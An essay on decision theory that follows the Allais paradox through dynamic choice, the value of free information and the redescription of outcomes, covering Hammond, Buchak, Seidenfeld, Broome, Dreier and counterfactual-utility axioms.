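The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates sophisticated choice with Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens. He would most like to hear them and sail home unrestrained, but he knows that their song will make him want to stay on their island for ever, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. This is sensible given what he expects to want later, although he suffers some discomfort and humiliation.

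The sophisticated Allais chooser pays to restrict her later choice, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. But the Sirens' song changed what Ulysses wanted, while her utilities and r stay the same throughout and she learns only which group her ticket is in. Her critics can therefore blame the fee on the preferences themselves. She ends up with a million minus the fee, when she could have had the whole million by declining to pay and then taking it.

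### Hammond's argument

The economist Peter Hammond turned this complaint into a proof that rational preferences satisfy independence. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates and refines an argument from 1988. For trees with known probabilities, its premises are roughly these:

1. The person has some way of choosing in every finite decision tree, whatever lotteries it contains.
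2. When she reaches a node, she chooses as she would if the rest of the tree were the whole tree.
3. Only the final prizes and their overall probabilities matter, so she can multiply the probabilities along each path.
4. In any tree, she ends up with what she would have picked if somebody had offered her all the lotteries attainable in that tree at once.

The premises imply independence. Suppose a decision tree leads with probability p to a choice between L and M, and otherwise to N. The second premise implies that she picks L at the decision node exactly when she would pick it from L and M alone. The third implies that her two plans amount to the lotteries pL + (1 − p)N and pM + (1 − p)N. The fourth implies that she must end up with whichever of these lotteries she would have picked directly. She therefore ranks the two lotteries in the same order as L and M, as independence requires.

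The premises also exclude cyclic preferences. Suppose somebody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pick A if offered all three. In a decision tree where she either takes B or goes on to a choice between A and C, she would pick C at the second choice. She therefore can't end up with A, even though she would pick it from all three. Similar trees create the same problem if she would instead pick B or C from the three.

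Hammond defines preference by what a person picks from a pair of options, so completeness holds by definition. One objection is that a traveller can pick Austin over Boston without being able to compare them. Continuity does not follow from Hammond's premises, because a person with lexical preferences satisfies them all. He adds it as a separate assumption to obtain expected utility.

Hammond says the argument is about avoiding regrettable consequences, meaning the results of foreseeable mistakes rather than bad luck. The model is an example Savage gave when explaining why he had changed his mind about Allais's lotteries. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not pay $93.85 for a radio. He has made an error because $93.85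 buys the same things whether he spends it by itself or with a larger sum. Allais and Savage disagreed about whether a risk is similarly worth the same by itself as within a larger gamble, so the example does not settle their dispute.

### Which premise to reject

Anyone who makes Allais's choices must reject at least one of the premises. The first is probably true. As Gustafsson argued about the job candidate with cyclic preferences, a person's rationality should not depend on whether she happens to face the decision trees that would cause her trouble.

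She could give up the third premise and treat a two-stage lottery differently from a single draw. Suppose she first works out the gamble's value at the decision node, which is 1.65, and then treats the gamble as a sure prize of that value when she evaluates the earlier draw. The plan to gamble is then worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.65, or about 1.008, so she prefers it to a sure million. She plans to gamble and carries out her plan. But she still values R₁ at only 0.9901 as a single draw, so she would pay to have the same ticket drawn in two stages, even though her chance of each prize would stay the same.

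*Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* gives conditions under which people who do not maximise expected utility can keep to their plans while ignoring past risks. Hammond's premises imply independence when they hold for every decision tree, so these conditions must either restrict the trees people face or relax one of the other premises.

The sophisticated chooser rejects the fourth premise. Offered S₁ and R₁ directly, she takes S₁, but in the tree without the fee option she ends up with R₁. She can say, as Ulysses could, that the plan to take the million at the decision node was never open to her, because she knew she would not carry it out. But she is also like the job candidate, who knew she would not decline the dean's last offer and so paid $20 for a contract she could have kept for nothing. Anyone who thinks this discredits the candidate's preferences has the same reason to object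 to the Allais chooser's.

The Allais chooser still differs from the candidate because she has a best plan, which is to take the million. If she can rationally stick to it, she doesn't need to gamble or pay. The candidate had no best plan to stick to, since she could have had any of the three contracts for free but preferred another contract to each of them.

### Whether past risks still count

Edward McClennen and Mark Machina rejected the second premise to defend people who violate independence. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen points out that Hammond's principle implies, among other things, that a decision tree's structure does not affect the results of choosing in it. A resolute chooser satisfies that requirement, since she gets a million whether she chooses before or after the draw, and violates only the requirement to treat the decision node as a new problem.

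Machina argued in 1989 that a risk someone has run can still matter after she has escaped it. On this view, the woman at the decision node should still count the 89 tickets she might have held. She then values the million at 1 and the gamble at 0.9901, as before, and takes the million because she prefers it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that choosing against one's preferences to fulfil an earlier plan seems to defy the notion of preference. If the woman cares about keeping her commitments, the description of the outcomes should include this. If she is not free to gamble when she reaches the node, the tree shows a choice she does not have. This is a serious difficulty for a person who, all things considered, would rather gamble but takes the million anyway. It has less force against Machina, because on that account she really does prefer the million at the node.

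But Machina's account has a strange consequence. Imagine two women with the same utilities and the same r, each choosing between a sure million and the gamble. If they had held one of the other 89 tickets, the first would have received a million and the second nothing. The first takes the million and the second gambles, although they face identical futures and both know they hold none of those 89 tickets. Each must also remember every risk she has run that might bear on the choice, and decide how far back to go. The philosopher Rachael Briggs has similarly complained that Buchak's theory deprives people of a valuable way to simplify their decisions.

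Thoma argued in 2019, according to Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, that resolute choice also has the advantage of letting risk-averse people bring their single choices into line with what they want in the long run. For example, Samuelson's colleague refused one bet on a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100, but wanted a hundred of them. Suppose his utility is proportional to money and he follows Buchak's formula with r(q) = q². A single bet is then worth −100 + ¼ × 300 = −25 dollars to him, but the series of a hundred is worth about $4,150, because its total is very likely to be well above zero.

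Buchak's theory therefore allows both of his wishes. But if he can stop at any time and considers each bet afresh, he will reason backwards from the last bet, as in Samuelson's proof, and never start. He gets the whole series only if he is resolute.

Ye reports that the disagreement may depend on what a person is. If she is a series of momentary selves with separate interests, the woman at the decision node has no reason to defer to her earlier self's plans. But she may reasonably judge her choices as parts of one plan if she is a single agent extended over time. This second view makes resoluteness easier to understand, though it does not by itself explain why she should keep to a plan when, considering the remaining options on their merits, she would now choose something else.

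### Seidenfeld's test

Hammond's argument counts equally against people who violate independence and people whose preferences are incomplete. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, proposed a test that separates them. Under this test, if a person is indifferent between the best options at a later decision node, replacing one of these options with the other should not affect how she ranks her options at the start.

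The Allais chooser fails. Let X be a sum between 1 and 5 million that has a utility of 1.65 for her, so that at the decision node she is indifferent between X and the gamble. At the start, the whole tree is worth about 1.008 to her if the node leads to X and 0.9901 if it leads to the gamble. She would therefore refuse to swap the tree for a sure million if the node leads to X, but agree to if it leads to the gamble, even though she will be indifferent between the two when she reaches the node.

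Someone whose preferences have gaps passes the test if a set of utility functions represents those preferences. She is indifferent between two options only when they have the same expected utility on every function in the set, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the expected utility of her initial options on any function. If she cannot compare two options, she is not indifferent between them, and the test does not apply. Seidenfeld therefore thought it better to give up a complete ordering than independence.

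McClennen, Hammond and Rabinowicz all criticised the test. The Allais chooser can reply that it requires her to accept independence for options she is indifferent between, which is part of what she denies. Seidenfeld's example makes that denial harder to defend, because she can no longer explain the difference by saying that she will want the wrong thing later. But if risks she has already run still affect her preferences, as Machina thought, she is not indifferent between X and the gamble at the node, and the test does not apply.

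### Paying not to know

The announcement about the 89 tickets gives the woman information, so we can restate her problem as a choice about whether to learn something. Suppose that she must choose between S₁ and R₁, and somebody offers to tell her first, for free, whether her ticket is one of the eleven. If she listens and it is, she will choose R₁. If it is not, she will get a million whichever she chooses. Listening therefore has the same results as choosing R₁. If she chooses without listening, she gets S₁, which she prefers, so she would pay not to be told.

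In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that no one who maximises expected utility would do this. Pettigrew (2024) points out in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that Janina Hosiasson had already proved the result in 1931, and that Frank Ramsey's notes show he knew of it too. The theorem assumes that the evidence is free, that it truthfully identifies which of several mutually exclusive possibilities holds, and that the person will update her probabilities correctly. Under these conditions, looking first never has a lower expected utility than choosing now. It has a higher one if there is some chance that the evidence will show another option to be better than her original choice.

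True evidence can mislead, even when seeking it raises expected utility. In Pettigrew's example, a person thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to her, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected utility of 7, so she stays in. If she learns that it is not raining, the expected utility of going out rises to 10, so she goes out. If it is windy, she then gets 6 instead of 8. But asking whether it is raining still has an expected utility of ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 8, or about 9.3, which is more than the 8 she gets if she doesn't ask.

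The proof generalises this calculation. Whatever the person learns, she will then choose an option that is at least as good, by her new probabilities, as the one she would have chosen without looking. The expected utility of an option now is the average of its expected utilities after each possible discovery, weighted by the probability of that discovery. So if looking is at least as good as not looking whatever she finds out, it is also at least as good when judged beforehand. The averaging step fails under Buchak's formula, because the value of an option now need not be the average of its later values.

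*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) explains that every theory that permits Allais's choices has this consequence for people who choose in the sophisticated way. In one pair or the other, learning whether the ticket is one of the eleven would reverse their preference. The paper also credits Peter Wakker with showing in 1988 that, more generally, any violation of the sure-thing principle can lead people to avoid free information.

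The aversion does not depend on the attraction of a sure prize. Ye gives an example with two lotteries, neither of them safe.

| | Chance 1/6 | Chance 1/3 | Chance 1/2 | Value now | Value if the last state is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| Second lottery | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.22 |

With r(q) = q², a person now prefers the first lottery. If she learns that the last state is ruled out, she will switch to the second. If the last state is the true one, both lotteries give her nothing. Asking therefore has the same results as choosing the second lottery, so she would rather not ask.

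### Buchak's defence

In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak defends such people by pointing to the risk of misleading evidence. Evidence that could change a decision nearly always has some chance of changing it for the worse. In Allais's first pair, this happens if the woman holds ticket 1. She learns that she is among the eleven, takes the gamble and loses a million she would otherwise have had. The gains in the other cases always make up for this possibility if a person maximises expected utility, but they may not if she gives extra weight to the worst results.

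This explains the refusal well, but the refusal still looks like an intellectual failing. Buchak therefore distinguishes instrumental rationality, which is about pursuing goals well, from epistemic rationality, which is about forming beliefs well. Avoiding the evidence may serve the woman's goals even if she ought to look at it for the sake of accurate beliefs.

Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that Buchak cannot separate the two in this way. If gathering evidence is epistemically rational when it promotes accurate beliefs, then it is a gamble on how accurate one's beliefs will be. Someone who is cautious in pursuing goals generally should be cautious in pursuing this one too. They show that, on Buchak's formula, such a person may then pursue accuracy better by avoiding the evidence. They leave open whether this discredits the caution or shows that avoiding evidence can be reasonable. Buchak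 could insist that people should pursue accuracy by its ordinary expected value, but she would then need to explain why caution is reasonable about money and health but not about truth.

A resolute chooser has no such trouble. Without a weather forecast, the walker can plan either to take her umbrella or to leave it. A forecast gives her two more plans, to follow it or to do the opposite. As Ye argues, free evidence only adds to the plans available, so the best plan with it cannot be worse than the best plan without it. The woman with the lottery ticket can listen to the announcement and take S₁ regardless. She fears her own response to the information, but she has no reason to if she is certain to follow the plan that was best before she heard it.

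In reply to criticisms by Pettigrew and Briggs, Buchak maintains that people who follow the formula are rational, but concedes that the arguments "highlight some costs" of the theory. "Cost" seems the right word for most of what the trees show. The woman never holds contradictory preferences at one time, and the same utilities and the same r produce all her rankings. The most she will pay to have the gamble removed is worth 0.0099 units of utility, which is the value she places at the start on having S₁ instead of R₁. A person who thinks that expected utility theory forbids reasonable caution may prefer to accept such costs.

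They are harder to accept for a sophisticated chooser, because her fee protects her only from her own later choice. Resolute choice would remove the fee, but it fits awkwardly with Buchak's reason for counting the last 89 tickets, which was that they help determine the worst outcome each option can bring. Once the announcement has ruled those tickets out, they no longer affect the worst outcome. If that is why they mattered, the woman has no reason to keep counting them and will want to gamble.

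## How finely outcomes may be described

Buchak, Machina and the defenders of weighted-linear utility accommodate Allais's choices by changing the formula. Another approach is to keep the formula and describe the prizes more finely. The description of an outcome is supposed to include everything the chooser cares about, but Allais's lotteries mention only money. A woman who chooses R₁ and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a sure million. If she chooses R₂ and draws the same ticket, she gets nothing when she would probably have got nothing anyway. If she minds the first result more, the two are different outcomes.

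| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| R₁ | nothing, having turned down a sure million | 5 million | 1 million |
| S₂ | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| R₂ | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

R₁ and R₂ no longer match on the first eleven tickets, so neither the sure-thing principle nor independence connects her two choices. Let ordinary nothing have a utility of 0 and a million a utility of 1, and write r for the utility of nothing after turning down a sure million. She maximises expected utility in both choices if u(5m) is more than 1.1 and

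r < 11 − 10·u(5m).

From this we can work out how strongly she must feel about having turned down the million. If u(5m) is 1.2, r must be below −1, so having turned down the million must lower the utility of ending up with nothing by more than the difference in utility between nothing and a million. If u(5m) is 2, r must be below −9.

### The mother's coin

Harsanyi's planner was indifferent about which of two people got the better outcome, and so had to be indifferent between picking one of them and tossing a coin. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is fairer. In Machina's version, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Her preference violates independence, which implies that a toss between two equally good results is exactly as good as either.

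Switching to Buchak's formula or the weighted-linear one does not account for the mother's preference for a toss, because if the two results have the same utility, both formulas give every lottery between them that utility. But her preference makes sense if "the girl gets the treat by winning a fair toss" is a better outcome than "the girl gets the treat because her mother picked her". If the results of a fair toss have a utility of 1 and the others 0.9, the toss has an expected utility of 1 and choosing a child has 0.9.

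The new description also explains why the mother does not keep tossing. If all that mattered was who got the treat, then after the girl won, the mother would want to toss again for the same reason she wanted the first toss. Once the toss is part of the outcome, giving the girl the treat is worth 1, and a second toss cannot improve on that. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, point out that preferences for fairness raise the same questions about keeping to a plan as risk aversion does. Verbeek, in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, argues that the mother violates one of two assumptions, either that only what a person values should determine her choices or that her choices should depend only on the future. Redescribing the outcomes is one way to make her behaviour consistent with both.

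It also makes the Allais chooser's choices consistent with her plans. In both of the two-stage draws, anyone who gambles at the decision node and loses has turned down a sure million. Given the condition on r, she therefore plans to take the million at that node in both trees, and does so. But this means she rejects a two-stage gamble with exactly the same chances of money as R₂, though she accepts R₂ as a single draw.

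### If every difference counts

Nothing so far limits what may go into the description of an outcome. If we label every prize with the lottery it came from, "a million from S₁" and "a million from S₂" become different outcomes. We can then fit any ranking of Allais's four lotteries by giving every prize in the top lottery a utility of 4, every prize in the next a utility of 3, and so on. The lotteries' expected utilities are then 4, 3, 2 and 1, which matches the ranking. The same method would fit the preferences of somebody who ranked a certainty of nothing above a certainty of a million.

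Finer descriptions remove cycles just as easily. The job candidate who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A can distinguish "A when B was the alternative" from "A when C was the alternative". Her three choices then involve six different outcomes, so they no longer form a cycle.

In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) trace the worry about redescribing outcomes to the first counterexamples. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that, once we redescribe Allais's prizes, "no longer is zero the same as zero". Tversky warned in 1975 that without constraints on how we interpret outcomes, expected utility theory becomes "empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

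The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, accepts that any behaviour can fit the theory and thinks this is as it should be. We can always imagine a person whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way, and for her the behaviour is a good means to that goal. Schwarz regards much of the dispute as verbal. Economists usually apply utility to material goods because they want to predict what people will buy. Philosophers want a general account of how to pursue goals, so they apply utility to everything a person ultimately cares about. On the philosophers' view, a list of money prizes is not the correct starting description of the outcomes.

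Under this reply, the theory still rules out some combinations of goals and choices, even when it would allow each alone. Suppose a woman makes Allais's choices but does not care whether she turned down a sure million. Winning nothing then has the same utility for her whether or not she turned the million down, so her choices conflict with her goals. To apply the theory, we need to know her goals without inferring them from the choices we are judging. Someone who thinks utilities measure real desires can look for those desires directly. A constructivist, for whom utilities only summarise preferences, has to look at the rest of her preferences.

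### Broome, Dreier and Pettit on what may count

In *Weighing Goods*, Broome proposes that we count two outcomes as different exactly when they differ in a way that would justify preferring one to the other. This rules out distinguishing outcomes by label alone, since it isn't rational to care for its own sake whether a million came from S₁ or S₂. It probably still allows the mother to distinguish a fair toss from favouritism.

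Applying the rule requires a view about what is worth caring about, which the four axioms do not supply. Two people who accept independence can therefore disagree about whether the Allais chooser violates it, because they disagree about whether it is rational to regret turning down a million. A follower of Savage might consider the regret irrational. He would then treat winning nothing as the same outcome whether or not the chooser had turned down a million, and conclude that the chooser violates independence. Someone who considers the regret reasonable will count two outcomes and find no violation.

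Broome uses this point against "moderate Humeanism", the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. If we cannot tell whether preferences are coherent until we know which differences it is rational to care about, rationality must involve more than coherence. Mamou (2018) replies in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that this does not undermine the view, because decision theory assumes that a description covers what matters to the person, without assessing whether those things should matter.

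Schwarz raises a different difficulty. Suppose rationality requires indifference between x and y, but somebody prefers x and would pay to get it. Under Broome's rule, x and y are the same outcome and so have the same utility, which means she fails to maximise expected utility if she pays for x. It seems better to say that her desire is irrational but her choice serves it well. Schwarz makes the same objection to a similar rule of Gustafsson's, which treats outcomes as the same only when rationality requires indifference between them.

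The word "rational" in Broome's rule is also ambiguous, as Baccelli and Mongin show with an example of Sen's. A guest offered three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one, but when the largest is missing, she takes the smaller of the other two. No ranking of the slices by size fits both choices. Her choices are consistent if she avoids the largest available slice out of politeness. Whether politeness is a good reason to take less cake is a separate question about manners, which decision theorists usually leave aside.

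James Dreier objected in 1996 that a possible reason for a choice may not be the person's actual reason. We could excuse almost any inconsistent choices by attributing an unusual preference to the person who made them, but if she lacks that preference, her choices are still inconsistent. If the guest took the smaller slice by mistake, for example, politeness does not make her choices consistent. Buchak draws a rule from Dreier's work that two outcomes count as different if and only if the person actually prefers one to the other. She draws another rule from Philip Pettit's work, that two outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in some property that the person desires or wants to avoid.

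Pettit's rule has the advantage of pointing to the mother's reasons. She distinguishes the outcomes because she values fairness, and she can value it in many other situations. But Baccelli and Mongin doubt that the rule often gives different answers from Dreier's, since the properties a person desires explain her preferences. They think Dreier's rule is the best of the three but hard to apply. Dreier suggested asking people how they distinguish outcomes. The guest could answer, but an Allais chooser who says she feared regret has not told us which results in the table she would count as different.

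Dreier's and Pettit's rules require no judgement about which desires are reasonable, so they permit strange ones. Under these rules, someone who really cared which lottery her million came from could rank Allais's lotteries in any order without breaking an axiom. Broome's rule forbids more, but it relies on a prior view of what is worth wanting.

### Regret and disappointment

Baccelli and Mongin think the usual redescription of Allais's lotteries is incomplete. If regret matters on ticket 1, it should also matter on tickets 2–11, where someone who chose the safer lottery misses out on 5 million. Regret is usually defined by comparing what a person got with what the other option would have paid on the same ticket. On ticket 1, R₁ and R₂ both pay nothing, while S₁ and S₂ both pay a million. Theories that measure regret ticket by ticket therefore assign the same regrets to both pairs. These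 theories satisfy the sure-thing principle but can't produce Allais's choices when the same ticket decides both lotteries.

Disappointment depends on how what a person got compares with what she might have got from the same lottery. R₁ pays 1.39 million on average and R₂ pays 0.5 million, so ending with nothing is more disappointing after R₁. Suppose that winning nothing, 1 million and 5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5, and that falling s million short of the average lowers utility by 0.1√s. With disappointment included, the expected utility of S₁ is 1, R₁ about 0.983, S₂ about 0.080 and R₂ about 0.086. The woman therefore makes Allais's choices, but her ranking of money lotteries violates the sure-thing principle.

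Baccelli and Mongin conclude that neither feeling can both account for the choices and save the principle. This is a demanding standard, because Allais's choices violate the principle by definition as long as the prizes are amounts of money. If an outcome includes the shortfall, the woman in the example averages utilities. But Baccelli and Mongin fairly object to how this saves the principle. Even on the last 89 tickets, a million from S₁ is no disappointment and a million from R₁ is a slight one, so the lotteries no longer share any result and the principle holds only because it never applies. They would prefer a description under which the principle, together with one of the choices, implied the other choice.

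### Guala's alternative to testing

Another response to the charge of emptiness is to stop using the theory as a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Francesco Guala with the view that expected utility theory is a principle for organising descriptions of people's desires and beliefs, not a standard for judging them. Guala's *Paradigmatic Experiments* takes a similar view of the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The paper argues that the game was never a good test of economic theory, and that researchers now use it mostly to observe unusual preferences and local norms.

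On this approach, the mother's preference for tossing a coin is evidence of what she values. If she would pay up to fifty cents to borrow a coin, we learn roughly how much fairness is worth to her in this case. This measurement is useful only if we can infer something from it about her other choices. If she tosses coins for treats but always gives the same child the front seat, "fairness" may be only a name for how she hands out treats. The Encyclopedia mentions a related constraint, that an account of someone's preferences should balance fit against simplicity across all of them.

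Guala's *Has Game Theory Been Refuted?* (2005) denies that game theory is a tautology, or that it can absorb every anomaly by refining preferences. But anyone who uses expected utility only to organise descriptions has no basis for calling the Allais chooser irrational when she violates it, and can only look for a better description of what she wants.

### Lotteries that nobody could offer

Finer descriptions also create a problem for the theorem itself. Its proof matches each outcome with a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, so it assumes that the person can rank every lottery over the listed outcomes, including those that give one outcome for certain.

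This is harmless with money prizes. But nobody can be certain to receive "nothing, and disappointed, because the average payoff was 1.39 million", because if she were certain to get nothing, the average payoff would be zero. Nor can the girl be certain to win a fair toss. Savage's theory has the same problem, since it requires preferences among all possible assignments of outcomes to states of the world. In the Encyclopedia's example, one such assignment gives a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

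If a preference is a disposition to choose, a person may have none about options that nobody could offer her. If it is a judgement, she can perhaps compare them in imagination, as she can compare the fates of two characters in a novel. But the theorem needs her comparisons to be consistent and to fix the exact probability at which she is indifferent. Without them, the utilities are no longer unique. Suppose winning nothing has utility 0, 1m has utility 1 and 5m has utility 1.2, and let r be the utility of winning nothing after turning down a sure 1m. Allais's two choices then fit any value of r below −1.

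One response is to leave the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework. Jeffrey's decision theory assigns desirability to propositions and does not require every possible lottery. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson extend it to include propositions about what would have happened. How bad it is to win nothing can then depend on whether another choice would have guaranteed a prize. Their theory represents both Allais's and Diamond's preferences as maximising desirability, though in their terminology this is not expected utility maximisation.

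### Counterfactual utility

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) keeps the four axioms and enlarges the set of outcomes. It begins with a doctor choosing between a standard treatment and an experimental drug. A doctor who takes "do no harm" seriously may think it worse to kill a patient with the new drug than to let one die whom the drug would have saved. Her utilities then depend both on what happens and on what would have happened under the other treatment. Critics had objected that preferences of this kind violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

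Koch and colleagues describe an outcome by the decision made and the results that every available decision would have had. The original theorem then applies unchanged. If the doctor's preferences between lotteries over these longer descriptions satisfy the four axioms, she maximises the expected value of a counterfactual utility that is unique except for its zero and unit.

They apply this to Kahneman and Tversky's example, in which most people reversed their preference between 3,000 and 4,000 pounds when both chances of winning were divided by four. If outcomes are described only by the money won, each option in the second pair is an option from the first mixed with the same three-quarters chance of nothing, so the reversal violates independence. On the longer description, "nothing" includes which lottery the person chose and what the other would have paid, so the two mixtures no longer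 share a third lottery.

For a utility that fits both choices, they use a formula from the regret theorist David Bell. It adds 1 − e^(−λd) to the money received, where d is that amount minus what the other lottery would have paid. With independent draws, the formula gives the observed choices when λ is 0.003 or more. But it implies very strong regret. Even when λ is 0.0024, close to the lowest value that works, getting nothing when the other lottery would have paid 4,000 is as bad as losing nearly 15,000.

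The violations return if we describe the options only by their actual results. Suppose a person cares only about getting a higher number than the option she turned down would have given her. Each option independently draws one of its three numbers at random.

| Option | Possible numbers | Beats | Chance of beating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 4, 9 | b | 5/9 |
| b | 1, 6, 8 | c | 5/9 |
| c | 3, 5, 7 | a | 5/9 |

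Suppose someone choosing between pairs of options picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. If each outcome's description includes the rejected alternative, these choices don't form a cycle, because "a when the alternative was b" differs from "a when the alternative was c". But if she judges each swap only by the two options in front of her, a dealer can still charge her for a series of swaps that returns her to the option she started with. Consistency under the finer descriptions doesn't protect her from the losses that made cyclic preferences look irrational.

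The larger set also includes prospects that no doctor could bring about. Koch and colleagues ask a doctor to rank every policy, including one that gives the new drug only to patients it would save but the old treatment would not. Nobody can follow that policy, because we can't observe what both treatments would do to the same patient. This is less strange than a certainty of being disappointed, because the doctor can still judge that the policy would be good. But her utilities again depend on preferences she could never act on.

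Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil give an example that makes counterfactual utility look absurd. A player of Russian roulette must choose between a gun with a one-in-six chance of killing him and a gun with a one-in-seven chance. Suppose his utility is 1 if he survives the one-in-six gun when the other would have killed him, ½ if he survives the one-in-seven gun when the other would have killed him, and 0 otherwise. If the two guns' results are independent, his expected utility is 5/42 with the one-in-six gun and 3/42 with the one-in-seven gun, so he maximises expected utility by choosing the more dangerous gun.

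Koch and colleagues reply with a different example that uses the same numbers. A judge can release a defendant or demand cash bail. Five in six defendants would avoid rearrest if released, and six in seven would avoid it on bail. If whether a defendant would be rearrested after release is independent of whether they would be rearrested on bail, then bail would prevent a rearrest for about 14 per cent of defendants and cause one for about 12 per cent. A judge who thinks it much worse to cause harm by coercion than to fail to prevent harm may reasonably release the defendant.

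The same formula obeys the same axioms in both stories, so the axioms can't explain why it seems mad in one and defensible in the other. Koch and colleagues identify the extra condition that would exclude the formula in both. The condition requires indifference between two prospects with the same decision and the same chances of each actual result, whatever the other decisions would have led to. Adding it to the four axioms recovers ordinary utility, which depends only on the decision and its actual result. Anyone who calls the judge or the Allais chooser irrational on these grounds has to defend this condition, which is a claim about what people should care about.
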